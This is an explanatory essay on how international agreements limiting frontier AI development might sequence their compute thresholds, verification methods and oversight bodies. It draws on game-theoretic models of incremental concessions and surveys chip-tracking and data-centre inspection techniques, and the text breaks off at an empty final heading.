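# The order of verification, oversight bodies and capability thresholds in international AI agreements

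## The three things an AI agreement has to settle

An international agreement on frontier AI would be a deal among governments to limit, or at least monitor, the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Researchers have drafted several, but governments have not concluded one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that many government initiatives so far rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Negotiators have to decide what the agreement covers, how the parties will check on one another and who will do the checking. Sequencing is the order in which the parties settle these parts and then carry out what they promised. It is difficult because each part is hard to settle before the other two.

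The way frontier AI systems are built explains why most proposals look the way they do. In a training run, a program adjusts the system's internal numbers over weeks or months until its answers improve. This requires AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. Developers house them by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power and cooling to keep them running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. The other main inputs to AI are data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects, so they are the easiest of these inputs to control in a way that outsiders can check, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out.

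### The terms

In verification, one party judges whether another is keeping to the agreed rules. For example, inspectors might visit a data centre, compare its records with what the government declared and conclude that the declaration was honest. Monitoring means collecting the data used to make that judgement. A meter on the data centre's power supply is a monitoring device, but somebody still has to decide what its readings mean. Some writers, including Harack and colleagues, use "verification" for both.

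An oversight body is an institution that collects data, inspects, adjudicates or revises rules on behalf of the parties. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the agency's board can refer a suspected breach to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself.

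A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI system becomes subject to a duty or a ban. For example, a rule might ban the release of any model that could guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. A compute threshold uses the amount of training computation as a stand-in for capability, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold when it applies the label "systemic risk" to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is a tolerable substitute for capability because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. This is only an observed pattern, and it changes over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

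### How each part depends on the others

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to declare to each other every training run above a set size. This is a modest agreement, since neither state has to stop anything.

They start with the size, and choose 10²⁶ FLOP. A company in A then trains a model on 30,000 chips for ninety days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (all these figures are invented), the run uses about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the line. Afterwards the company refines the model with further training that uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A owes B a declaration only if this refinement counts as well as the initial bulk training, which would bring the total to 1.13 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A and B can therefore agree on the same number and believe that they have promised different things. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether to count refinement,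 and some would also count the computation a model uses once it is in service.

A capability threshold leaves even more room for dispute, because it is only as clear as the test used to measure it. Scholefield and colleagues describe such tests, known as evaluations, as an immature science in which rewording the questions can change the result considerably. They also relay an objection from Righetti, who has written on the design of these tests. He argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since being able to answer questions about biology does not mean it can help a novice build a weapon. States that wrote "dangerous biological capability" into a treaty would therefore have to agree on the test and on what a pass means. B would also have to be able to trust the test when it was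 used in A's laboratories, which is already a question of verification.

Engineers designing the verification method have the opposite problem, because they need to know what it must detect. Baker and colleagues divide the work into checking declared activity and looking for undeclared activity. For A and B, checking declared activity means confirming that a run was as large as its owner reported. Looking for undeclared activity means checking that known data centres have no unexplained computation, and that neither state has a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips.

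How hard verification is depends on the threshold. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because overseeing anything smaller could mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware. The other reason is that inspectors often rely on samples and approximations, so a small violation can be lost in statistical noise. A method that works for A and B at 10²⁶ FLOP might be useless at 10²⁴ FLOP.

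Harack and colleagues identify two more decisions that engineers cannot make for themselves. One is how much hardware the agreement covers. Negotiators could include only the leading AI chips, add older generations, or also include consumer graphics processors, which would make the number of devices enormous. The other is how much certainty the parties need. They imagine a flawless system that covers 80% of a state's hardware, and ask how worried the other side should be about the remaining 20%. They answer that this depends on the political reasons for the agreement.

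Verification depends only partly on the rule, however. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the problem is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run whatever tests the treaty calls for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly examines how governments could check a ban on certain research, while leaving open what exactly the ban should cover. This approach seems right up to a point, since researchers can build and test instruments without waiting for diplomats. But A would still have to accept a protocol for using those instruments in its data centres, and Baker and colleagues set aside how to specify good rules and which organisations should do the verifying.

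The last thing to settle is the oversight body. To recruit staff, its founders have to know whether they need people who can read power data, evaluate models or question employees. To obtain access, they have to tell A what the inspectors will want access to and why. They also have to decide whether the inspectors will examine data centres themselves or only check that A's own regulator is doing so. Harack and colleagues expect the side doing the checking to prefer direct inspection, which yields more reliable information, and the inspected side to prefer indirect inspection, which protects its secrets. All of this belongs in the body's mandate, which nobody can write without some idea of the rule and the verification method.

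Past treaties offer different models of oversight. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out a "challenge inspection" at short notice, which the state concerned has no right to refuse. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, a commission of officials from both countries settled questions by consensus. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process. A and B might manage with a joint commission. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI agreements need an international institution, but think one would be particularly valuable when three or more states have to follow a complicated procedure together.

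The threshold also depends on the oversight body, so each of the three decisions depends on another. Because better algorithms extract more capability from the same computation, increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold. Most proposals therefore provide for revision, and Scholefield and colleagues cite suggestions that range from a yearly conference to a review every couple of months. A and B cannot really settle on a number until they know who may change it and by what vote.

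Even a much smaller arrangement has the same parts. The United States and China plan a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

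Agreement is still possible. The dependence is in the design, so negotiators can draft a threshold, see how it affects the verification plan and revise it. How much the dependence obstructs them depends on how much they could lose if others cheated. Harack and colleagues recall that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades solving the problem of verification. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, in part because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. An agreement on frontier AI is probably closer to the chemical case, if governments take the strategic value of AI as seriously as they claim to.

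### Two kinds of order

A diplomat who asks for "verification first" may want the negotiators to finish the inspection rules before they discuss limits, which is a request about the order of negotiation. Or she may want inspectors inside the other side's data centres before her own country gives anything up. That is a request about the order of performance, the order in which the parties carry out their obligations under the agreement.

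The parts of an agreement can take effect in the opposite order from the one in which they were negotiated. A and B might settle the 10²⁶ threshold in the first month of talks, spend the next year on inspections, and still require technicians to install and test power meters in both countries before the first declaration is due. The threshold would then be agreed first but take effect last. Or they might work out the inspection rules in detail, choose the threshold on the final afternoon, and start declaring runs the next morning, with inspections to begin a year later. The order of negotiation is therefore a poor guide to which government takes the first risk.

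Performance also has an order within each round of checking. Harack and colleagues distinguish four steps: a state applies the rule, it commits to a record of what it did, the other side checks the record, and enforcement follows if something is wrong. The commitment can be a short cryptographic code that fixes the underlying data without revealing them, so that nobody can alter the record afterwards. A might complete a run in March, hand over the code in April and let B's experts examine the data in September. B would want a short gap, since A could be cheating throughout it. A would generally prefer a longer one, because holding the data back eases its security worries. The two governments could disagree about the length of the gap even if they had agreed on the threshold, the method and the body.

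States can also start carrying out an agreement before they have finished negotiating it. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that states observe a cap on training computation for a fixed period, while an organisation founded at the start of that period works out the conditions for relaxing the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also contains a staged approach, which begins with confidence-building and transparency measures and builds up to the full restrictions.

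### Which states have to take part

Most of this discussion assumes that A is the United States and B is China, or the reverse. These two countries have the strongest developers, and the gap between them is small. Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, assuming existing trends continue. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom VOA also quotes, said that the United States keeps an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If either country stayed outside an agreement, the other would be restraining itself while its nearest rival carried on. The two governments did agree in September 2026 to a dialogue on what Washington calls "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

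An agreement between A and B would still leave gaps. A developer can use chips that it does not own and that are in another country, because cloud companies rent out computing over the internet. Suppose the company in A runs its next training job in a data centre in state C, which has not signed the agreement. B's inspectors have no right to enter C, and unless the drafters planned for this case, it is unclear whether A has to declare the run.

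*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any place with enough capacity to violate an agreement must come under control. It adds that the computation needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would enable more actors to violate the agreement. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that was well behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. He proposes that signatories should be able to withdraw on four months' notice to stay ahead of such a state, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months.

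Third countries could also make a bargain easier. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state not strongly aligned with either side might host a data centre that both sides inspect and guard, where they could run checks that neither would trust in the other's territory.

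## Why neither side wants to go first

Even if A and B settle all three parts of their agreement, and each would be better off if both complied than if neither did, the agreement could still fail because one of them has to act first. Suppose A is to halt a large training run in January and B has promised to halt one in March. By February, B already has what it wanted from A and could gain more by letting its own run finish. A can foresee this in December, so it proposes that B go first. B refuses for the same reason. Disputes of this kind troubled the nuclear talks with North Korea and Iran.

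A might instead go first by letting B's inspectors into a data centre. This carries a further risk, because if B breaks its word, A can send the inspectors home but B keeps what they learned.

Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), attributed the reluctance to go first to the difficulty of making a convincing promise. A bargain needs a promise whenever one party's final action is outside the other's control. Companies can make convincing promises because courts enforce their contracts. Textbooks list the "right to be sued" among a corporation's privileges because nobody would lend to a company that no creditor could sue. Governments have no real equivalent, since no court can force a great power to halt a training run. Schelling gives the example of two donors who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second would like to keep the money,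 and because both donors know this, neither pays first.

### Splitting a concession into steps

Schelling proposed that the donors divide the million into a series of small contributions. Each can then test the other's good faith and stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one contribution. He similarly advised adversaries who do not trust each other on a large matter to settle some minor ones first, for practice. A record of successful small bargains also makes the next one easier to propose, because the other side is less likely to read the proposal as a sign of desperation.

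How small the steps must be depends on how much a party would lose by cheating. The following condition illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that A has taken its step and B must decide whether to take the matching one. If B cheats, it gains g at once. If it complies, cooperation continues and is worth v to B every year. A discovers cheating with probability p, L years later, and then ends the cooperation for good. B cares less about the future than about the present, so for each year that it has to wait it multiplies a benefit by δ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. If A catches B, B therefore loses v in year L, v in the year after that, and so on without end:

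vδ^L + vδ^(L+1) + vδ^(L+2) + … = v × δ^L / (1 − δ)

B may get away with it, so its expected loss is p times this sum. The step is safe, in the sense that B has no reason to cheat on it, if

g ≤ p × v × δ^L / (1 − δ)

Let cooperation be worth 10 a year, let δ be 0.8, and let the whole concession be worth 100 to a state that withholds it. If A is certain to discover cheating after one year, the largest safe step is 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40. A demand for the full 100 at once would give B a reason to cheat, but three equal steps of about 33 would not. Weaker or slower detection makes the steps smaller:

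| Chance of detection (p) | Years until detection (L) | Largest safe step | Equal steps needed | Years from first step to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 25.6 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 12.8 | 8 | 21 |

The last column assumes that the parties wait for the check on one step before they take the next. If they did not, B could cheat on several steps before A discovered the first. Slow detection therefore both shrinks the steps and lengthens the gaps between them. In this example, the parties finish in four years with a check that takes one year and catches only half of all cheating, but they need nine years with an infallible check that takes three. Both periods are long compared with the gap between the two leading countries, which Finke puts at about seven months. If negotiators had to choose, a faster check would probably be worth some loss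 of reliability.

The condition is a simplification that assumes the gain from cheating equals the size of the step and leaves out false accusations. It also assumes that A would end the cooperation, even though doing so would hurt A too. The condition has to hold for each side's own numbers, so a government that values the agreement less can only be trusted with smaller steps.

Above all, the condition assumes that cooperation keeps its value after the last step. If B had only two more years of benefits to lose, the largest safe step in the first row of the table would fall from 40 to 14.4. If B had nothing left to lose, it would cheat on the final step. A would foresee this and refuse to take its own step just before it, and the same reasoning would rule out each earlier step in turn.

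### Steps that nobody can take back

A's threat in this example is to withdraw something that B values. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) examines what happens when neither side can withdraw anything. In its model, two players each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. Each player gains from the other's cooperation and loses from its own. The paper mentions disarmament as a close example, because complex weapons may be hard to rebuild after a state has destroyed them.

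A player that cannot reverse its past concessions can punish a cheat only by withholding the further ones it had planned. The players therefore cannot move to full cooperation at once, since neither would have anything left to withhold. For the same reason, there is never a last step, and their cooperation keeps rising towards a limit it does not reach.

Cooperation often levels off below the level that would be best for both sides. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, each player gains the other's level of cooperation and loses half the square of its own, so the best level for both is 1. With the discount factor δ at 0.8, cooperation starts at 0.4 and rises gradually towards 0.8. Near the best level, a small increase by both sides brings them almost no net gain, while a player that skips its own increase still saves a worthwhile amount. If gains and losses are linear instead, sufficiently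 patient players can approach full cooperation, but less patient ones never begin.

An AI agreement would probably mix reversible and irreversible steps. A developer can restart a halted training run, but it cannot take back an algorithm it has published. Governments tend to ask each other for permanent concessions because these look more sincere, but Lockwood and Thomas give a reason to start with reversible ones. In their model, a small amount of reversibility makes cheating more tempting but strengthens the punishment for it even more, so the players can sustain more cooperation. By this reasoning, A and B would do better to start by pausing training than by destroying chips.

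In their model, players always do at least as well by moving simultaneously as by taking turns. But in the straight-line version, the loss from taking turns shrinks towards zero as players become more patient, and shortening each round has the same effect. If A and B could check each other's steps every week, it would matter little who went first. The model assumes that each player can see exactly what the other has done, which is a strong assumption for frontier AI.

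Taking turns can do more harm when the benefit depends on finishing a project. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) studied two partners who take turns contributing to a project until it is complete and cannot recover their contributions. The partners may leave the project unfinished even when it is worth more than the contributions it requires. Lockwood and Thomas note that in this model nobody contributes if neither partner would want to complete the project alone. Admati and Perry compared this with a "subscription game", in which the partners make pledges and contribute only once the pledges are enough to complete the project. The outcome is efficient because a partner who pledges first loses nothing if the other does not follow. A monitoring network that is useful only when it covers both countries resembles such a project, and A and B could each promise to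 build their half on condition that the other did.

Some concessions cannot be divided. Schelling, writing about threats, suggested that the parties leave out the indivisible part of an act and attach their terms to preparatory acts that come in stages. For AI, these might be building a data centre or delivering its chips. The completion of a trained model is harder to handle, because its owner can then copy it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that inspectors who detect a prohibited run only after the model is complete provide information but no warning. B would already have its whole gain, and A could not take any of it back.

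### What an inspected state gives away

States could make violations easier and faster to detect by letting inspectors in, but they often refuse. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain these refusals, because a state can dispel that fear by giving the other side enough access. But access reveals more than whether a state is complying. For example, an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

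In their model one state can arm itself and another can monitor it, and a deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must make secret arming a bad bet, which it does if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value the deal creates, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the arming state could secure once armed, V is what it would get if the other side punished it, and k is the cost of arming. As in the condition for a safe step, the expected loss from cheating must be at least as large as the gain. This sets a minimum level of monitoring, which is higher if the state can arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming.

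The security requirement limits how much inspections can reveal. The monitoring state must not learn so much from them that it would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal. If meeting the transparency requirement would mean revealing more than this limit allows, the two states cannot make a deal. They can do without inspections only if ordinary spying already meets the transparency requirement.

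Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to a belief that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure that Germany remained inferior. The great powers did limit construction of their largest warships, which they could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

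The pattern fits the theory well, but much of the evidence is what policymakers thought or said, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons may cite the risk of spying as a respectable excuse. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are a serious obstacle only because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger and sometimes helpful role, arguing that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible (summarised in New Books Network, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, 2026).

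Frontier AI is a mixed case under this theory. Coe and Vaynman expect less difficulty when the restricted activity needs a few large facilities that hold few other secrets, and more when it is small, quick or easy to pass off as civilian work. A frontier data centre is large and visible, but according to Daley, the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He expects a monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might infer from the same records years later with better AI, and Daley thinks these worries can reinforce one another.

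Opening a data centre is a worse first step than halting a training run, because A cannot take back any secrets B learns. If B then refuses to reciprocate, it keeps those secrets as part of its gain from walking out. A could open its least sensitive sites first, but B would then learn little about whether A was complying.

### Holding out for better terms

A state that expects to win the race may not want an agreement at all. Suppose one secret training run would give B a lead worth 500 in the units of the earlier example. Even if detection after a year were certain, cooperation would have to be worth 125 a year, rather than 10, to deter B from violating the agreement. Smaller steps would not help, because a single violation would secure the entire lead. Daley accepts that a leader who expected a lasting and decisive advantage would have no incentive to join even a scheme for mutual warning.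 He thinks such a scheme is most plausible while neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last.

Coe and Vaynman's model only seems to contradict this. They find that two states could always make a deal if monitoring revealed nothing except whether each was complying, however great the temptation to cheat, because both would save the cost of arming and of responding to it. But the weaker state would have to offer the stronger one concessions in their other disputes in return for restraint. If the stronger state expected to dominate without a deal, those concessions would have to be enormous, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing making them to prevent an advantage that the other did not yet have.

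Even when both sides want a deal, they may want different ones. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have to solve a bargaining problem before they reach the problem of enforcement. In his model, each state prefers a different one of two possible deals and holds out for it until one of them gives in. Both then have to keep the deal. Whether they will depends on much the same things that determine whether a step is safe: the gain from cheating, the delay before detection, how heavily the states discount the future, and what they would lose if cooperation ended.

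It had been common to think that a long shared future helps states to cooperate, since each has more to lose by cheating. Fearon agrees that it helps enforcement, but finds that it also makes them bargain harder. A patient state puts a high value on many years under the better deal and minds less about waiting for it. If neither side gives in at once, the expected wait in his model is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

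where x and y are one state's yearly shares under the better and the worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without any deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and that each side loses 0.1 a year by waiting. With the discount factor of 0.8 used above, the expected wait is about eleven months. With a factor of 0.9 it is about twenty-three months. The same change would raise the largest safe step, given certain detection after a year, from 40 to 90. Patience would let A and B carry out their agreement in fewer steps, but they would take twice as long to reach it.

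These figures apply only to outcomes in which some delay occurs, and the model also has outcomes in which one state gives in immediately. Fearon also acknowledges that real negotiators can usually choose among more than two deals. The model is an imperfect fit for a dispute over who acts first, because its prize is a better share every year, whereas the disadvantage of acting first may last only a few months. His argument applies best when the order fixes something lasting, such as a lead that one side keeps or a voting rule that the other could not later change.

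Fearon considers a state more powerful if it loses less from having no deal. That state is less willing to abide by terms that disadvantage it, so the only enforceable deals may be the ones that favour it. But his model assumes that both sides lose something by waiting. A country with the best AI systems might gain from delay if its lead grew during negotiations. Once that gain matched what it would get from the less favourable deal, it would lose nothing by holding out forever. The country that is behind may also be in no hurry if it expects to catch up, as McGuire suggested China does.

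Hard bargaining can be a partly encouraging sign. Fearon notes that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal that neither expects to hold, so a long dispute about terms suggests that they think they could enforce one. But A cannot easily tell whether B refuses to go first because it fears exploitation or because it wants better terms. A could learn more by offering small, simultaneous steps with quick checks, which would remove most of the risk of exploitation without changing the terms. If B still refused, and the checks did not threaten its secrets, it would probably be holding out for better terms.

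## Settling verification first

Small steps with quick checks might draw A and B into an agreement, but only if the checks exist. One way out of the deadlock is to build and test them before any government signs a limit. Harack and colleagues argue that reliable ways to detect cheating let states make deals they would otherwise have to refuse, even when both sides would gain. Their example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. New ways to verify missiles had widened the range of deals that the two governments could realistically consider.

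Starting with verification would help settle the capability threshold and the oversight body, since both depend partly on what the instruments can detect. Countries could also test the instruments without committing to anything. For example, engineers from A and B could try out a power meter together while both countries kept training models as before.

The engineers do need something definite to check. No instrument can confirm that a country's AI is "safe", but one might confirm that a certain group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), an article from Amodo, a firm that builds verification hardware, gives this as an example of a checkable claim. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how to turn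 broad goals into such claims. It describes three complementary approaches to verifying them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Going by the labels, a visiting inspector would belong to the first, a repeated calculation to the second and a monitoring device built into a data centre to the third.

Baker and colleagues divide the methods more finely, into six layers. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviewed by inspectors, and intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

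### Counting the chips

A chip inventory starts with declarations by the owners, which inspectors check against manufacturers' records and on-site counts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A hidden site may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, let many data centres act as one. Chip production involves few enough companies for outsiders to monitor it. Scher and Thiergart would locate the existing chips at a starting date and monitor them from then on, adding new ones as they leave the factory.

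The inventory shows how much computation a state could perform, but not what it did with the chips. To provide it, the state must reveal the size and location of its computing power. The importance of a small undeclared share depends on how many chips the state owns. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which covers a proposal by an author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. With the invented chip from the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. The undeclared 1% would need more than nine months to complete such a run if B owned a million chips, but only about a month if B owned ten million, assuming that B could make scattered chips work together efficiently.

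Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Scher and Thiergart note that this would reveal only a rough position and would spare the owner a visit from inspectors. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Existing chips probably need better protection against tampering before a rival government could rely on the locations they report.

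### Inspecting data centres

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. They would check the number of chips against the declared number and install cameras to check that none left the building. This requires permission to enter but no new technology, and more access can often make up for instruments that do not exist yet. But the methods available soonest are also among the most intrusive, because inspectors may see the rest of the building. Harack and colleagues advise governments to stop putting AI chips next to other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections would reveal less. A government can do this on its own, years before any agreement.

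A visit can also help show how the owner uses the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a finished model's answers to its users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during a big training run. An inspector could check the equipment without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. B could still use each group for small experiments that improve its algorithms. Even so, the check compares well with most of the alternatives, because inspectors would learn a lot about how the chips are used while seeing little of the owner's confidential information.

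### Records from the hardware

To learn what a chip computed, inspectors need a record that its owner cannot forge. Some leading AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets the chip process data that even the machine's operator cannot read. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran. Baker and colleagues expect features inside the chip to give the fullest view of its use and eventually the smallest margins of error. They worry most about security, because B would have to trust a device that a company in A may have designed. Owners might also have to replace older chips that are too easy to tamper with.

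Adding new features to the chips would be even harder. Harack and colleagues point out that it might require the active help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and that an outsider cannot examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. B could therefore never be sure that a verification feature had no hidden purpose.

A separate device avoids much of this difficulty. It does not have to be fast, so a factory with older equipment can make it. A and B could produce it together or take samples apart. A network tap, for instance, copies the traffic between chips and turns it into cryptographic codes that commit the owner to a record. Another design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, places a secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to, and an enclosure destroys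 the chip if anyone tampers with it.

Power meters are simpler and expose less sensitive information, but they also give inspectors less evidence. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish one kind of work from another when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead inspectors. Baker and colleagues would use the readings to estimate total computation roughly.

A code only proves that nobody has changed the record since. To find out whether the recorded work broke the rules, somebody has to examine the underlying data, which may include the model itself. A could send that data to the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues suggest. B would supply tests that A could not see in advance, and only the results would come out. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". If A and B could not build it, many of the records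 would be of little use to either.

### Re-running samples of declared work

The most direct test of a declaration is to repeat part of the work. Suppose the company in A divides its ninety-day run into 10,000 segments and saves a copy of the model after each. Once the company has fixed its records, B's experts pick segments at random, load the saved copy, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the results. If A falsified a fraction f of the segments, and repetition exposes every false segment that the experts pick, the chance of catching A after n segments is

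1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If A falsified 10% of the segments, re-running thirty sampled segments would catch it 96% of the time. If A falsified only 1%, thirty would catch it 26% of the time, and the experts would need about 300 for a 95% chance. On a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips like those in the original run, thirty segments would take about eight days and 300 about eighty-one, so re-running detects large falsifications much faster than small ones.

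The calculation makes the method look more reliable than it is, for two reasons. Re-running a computation on different equipment may not give exactly the same digits, so the experts have to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer could prepare code and data designed to pass the check. Baker and colleagues list detecting such preparations among the unsolved problems. Re-running also requires the most sensitive material, since the experts' machines have to process A's model, data and code.

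Inspectors can combine these methods in what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They add up the chip-hours that the known data centres could have supplied and subtract those used for verified work. If too few remain for a prohibited run, B cannot have carried one out there. With 100,000 chips, B has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 8% of them, so inspectors could rule it out after verifying more than 92% of the hours. With a million chips, they would have to verify more than 99.2%, so the same threshold becomes harder to police as data centres grow.

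Engineers have begun to test the equipment. Amodo reports that it is building a pilot system for re-running work, with network taps, on a rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo has an interest in presenting the field as promising, but published failures would give governments on both sides better evidence than a developer's assurance. Amodo's pilot is still far smaller than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

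### Spies, whistleblowers and interviews

Governments already collect information on each other's data centres through satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. These methods can reveal a large building or an unexplained power line, and they let a state check whether another state's declaration is complete. Harack and colleagues consider such methods unlikely to provide reliable, continuous knowledge of everything a rival computes. The monitored state does not have to agree to anything, but the state doing the monitoring may have trouble using what its spies find. If state A accused state B based on an agent's report, A would have to expose the agent or ask other governments to trust it without seeing the evidence.

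Frontier AI developers also employ many people, some of whom would know about a violation. A whistleblower programme gives them a protected way to report it, and interviews let inspectors compare their accounts for contradictions. Neither needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues consider this unclear because it depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The more cautious view seems better for a state programme, because an employee who reports a secret government project to a foreign inspector may risk prison or worse, rather than the career damage risked by someone who reports a company to a regulator. Engineers can also reveal trade secrets by accident in interviews.

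Several weak layers of verification can combine into a strong system. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a violation, there would be a 78% chance that at least one exposed it. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a small and loyal team would defeat both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues add that a system is only as strong as its weakest part, since B would choose the violation it could most easily hide. For example, B could use an undeclared data centre, which even flawless records from every declared one would not reveal.

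### How long the methods would take

Estimates of readiness differ mainly because they refer to different equipment:

| Method | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and visits to data centres | Immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps as little as several months to design, build and install | Harack and colleagues |
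| One design of secure processor beside the chip | Under two years to design and test, before installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| New features inside the chip | Several years before such chips are a meaningful share of the total | Harack and colleagues |
| Rules on all computation in data centres | Not verifiable now, but verifiable after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

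Harack and colleagues were deliberately pessimistic in assuming that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that inspectors would have to check even secret military uses. An agreement with narrower aims might be ready sooner. However, their timetable is optimistic about politics, because it counts only years in which governments make a serious effort.

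The cost is much less certain. Harack and colleagues leave open how much it would cost to monitor networks at scale, and they expect some agreements to need major investment in new infrastructure. Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Scher and Thiergart warn that some of the research has to be done in sequence, so a government that started late could not catch up simply by hiring more people. The projects they would start early include secure processors, trusted data centres and the tracking of existing chips.

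Some kinds of cooperation could go ahead even if states insisted on verification first. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool chips and researchers for a shared goal, since the members of a joint institution can see what it does. States could also share knowledge about AI risks, if the sender accepted that the recipient might misuse it. But most advocates of an agreement want a binding limit on training, which states cannot yet verify well.

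### How better monitoring can raise the standard

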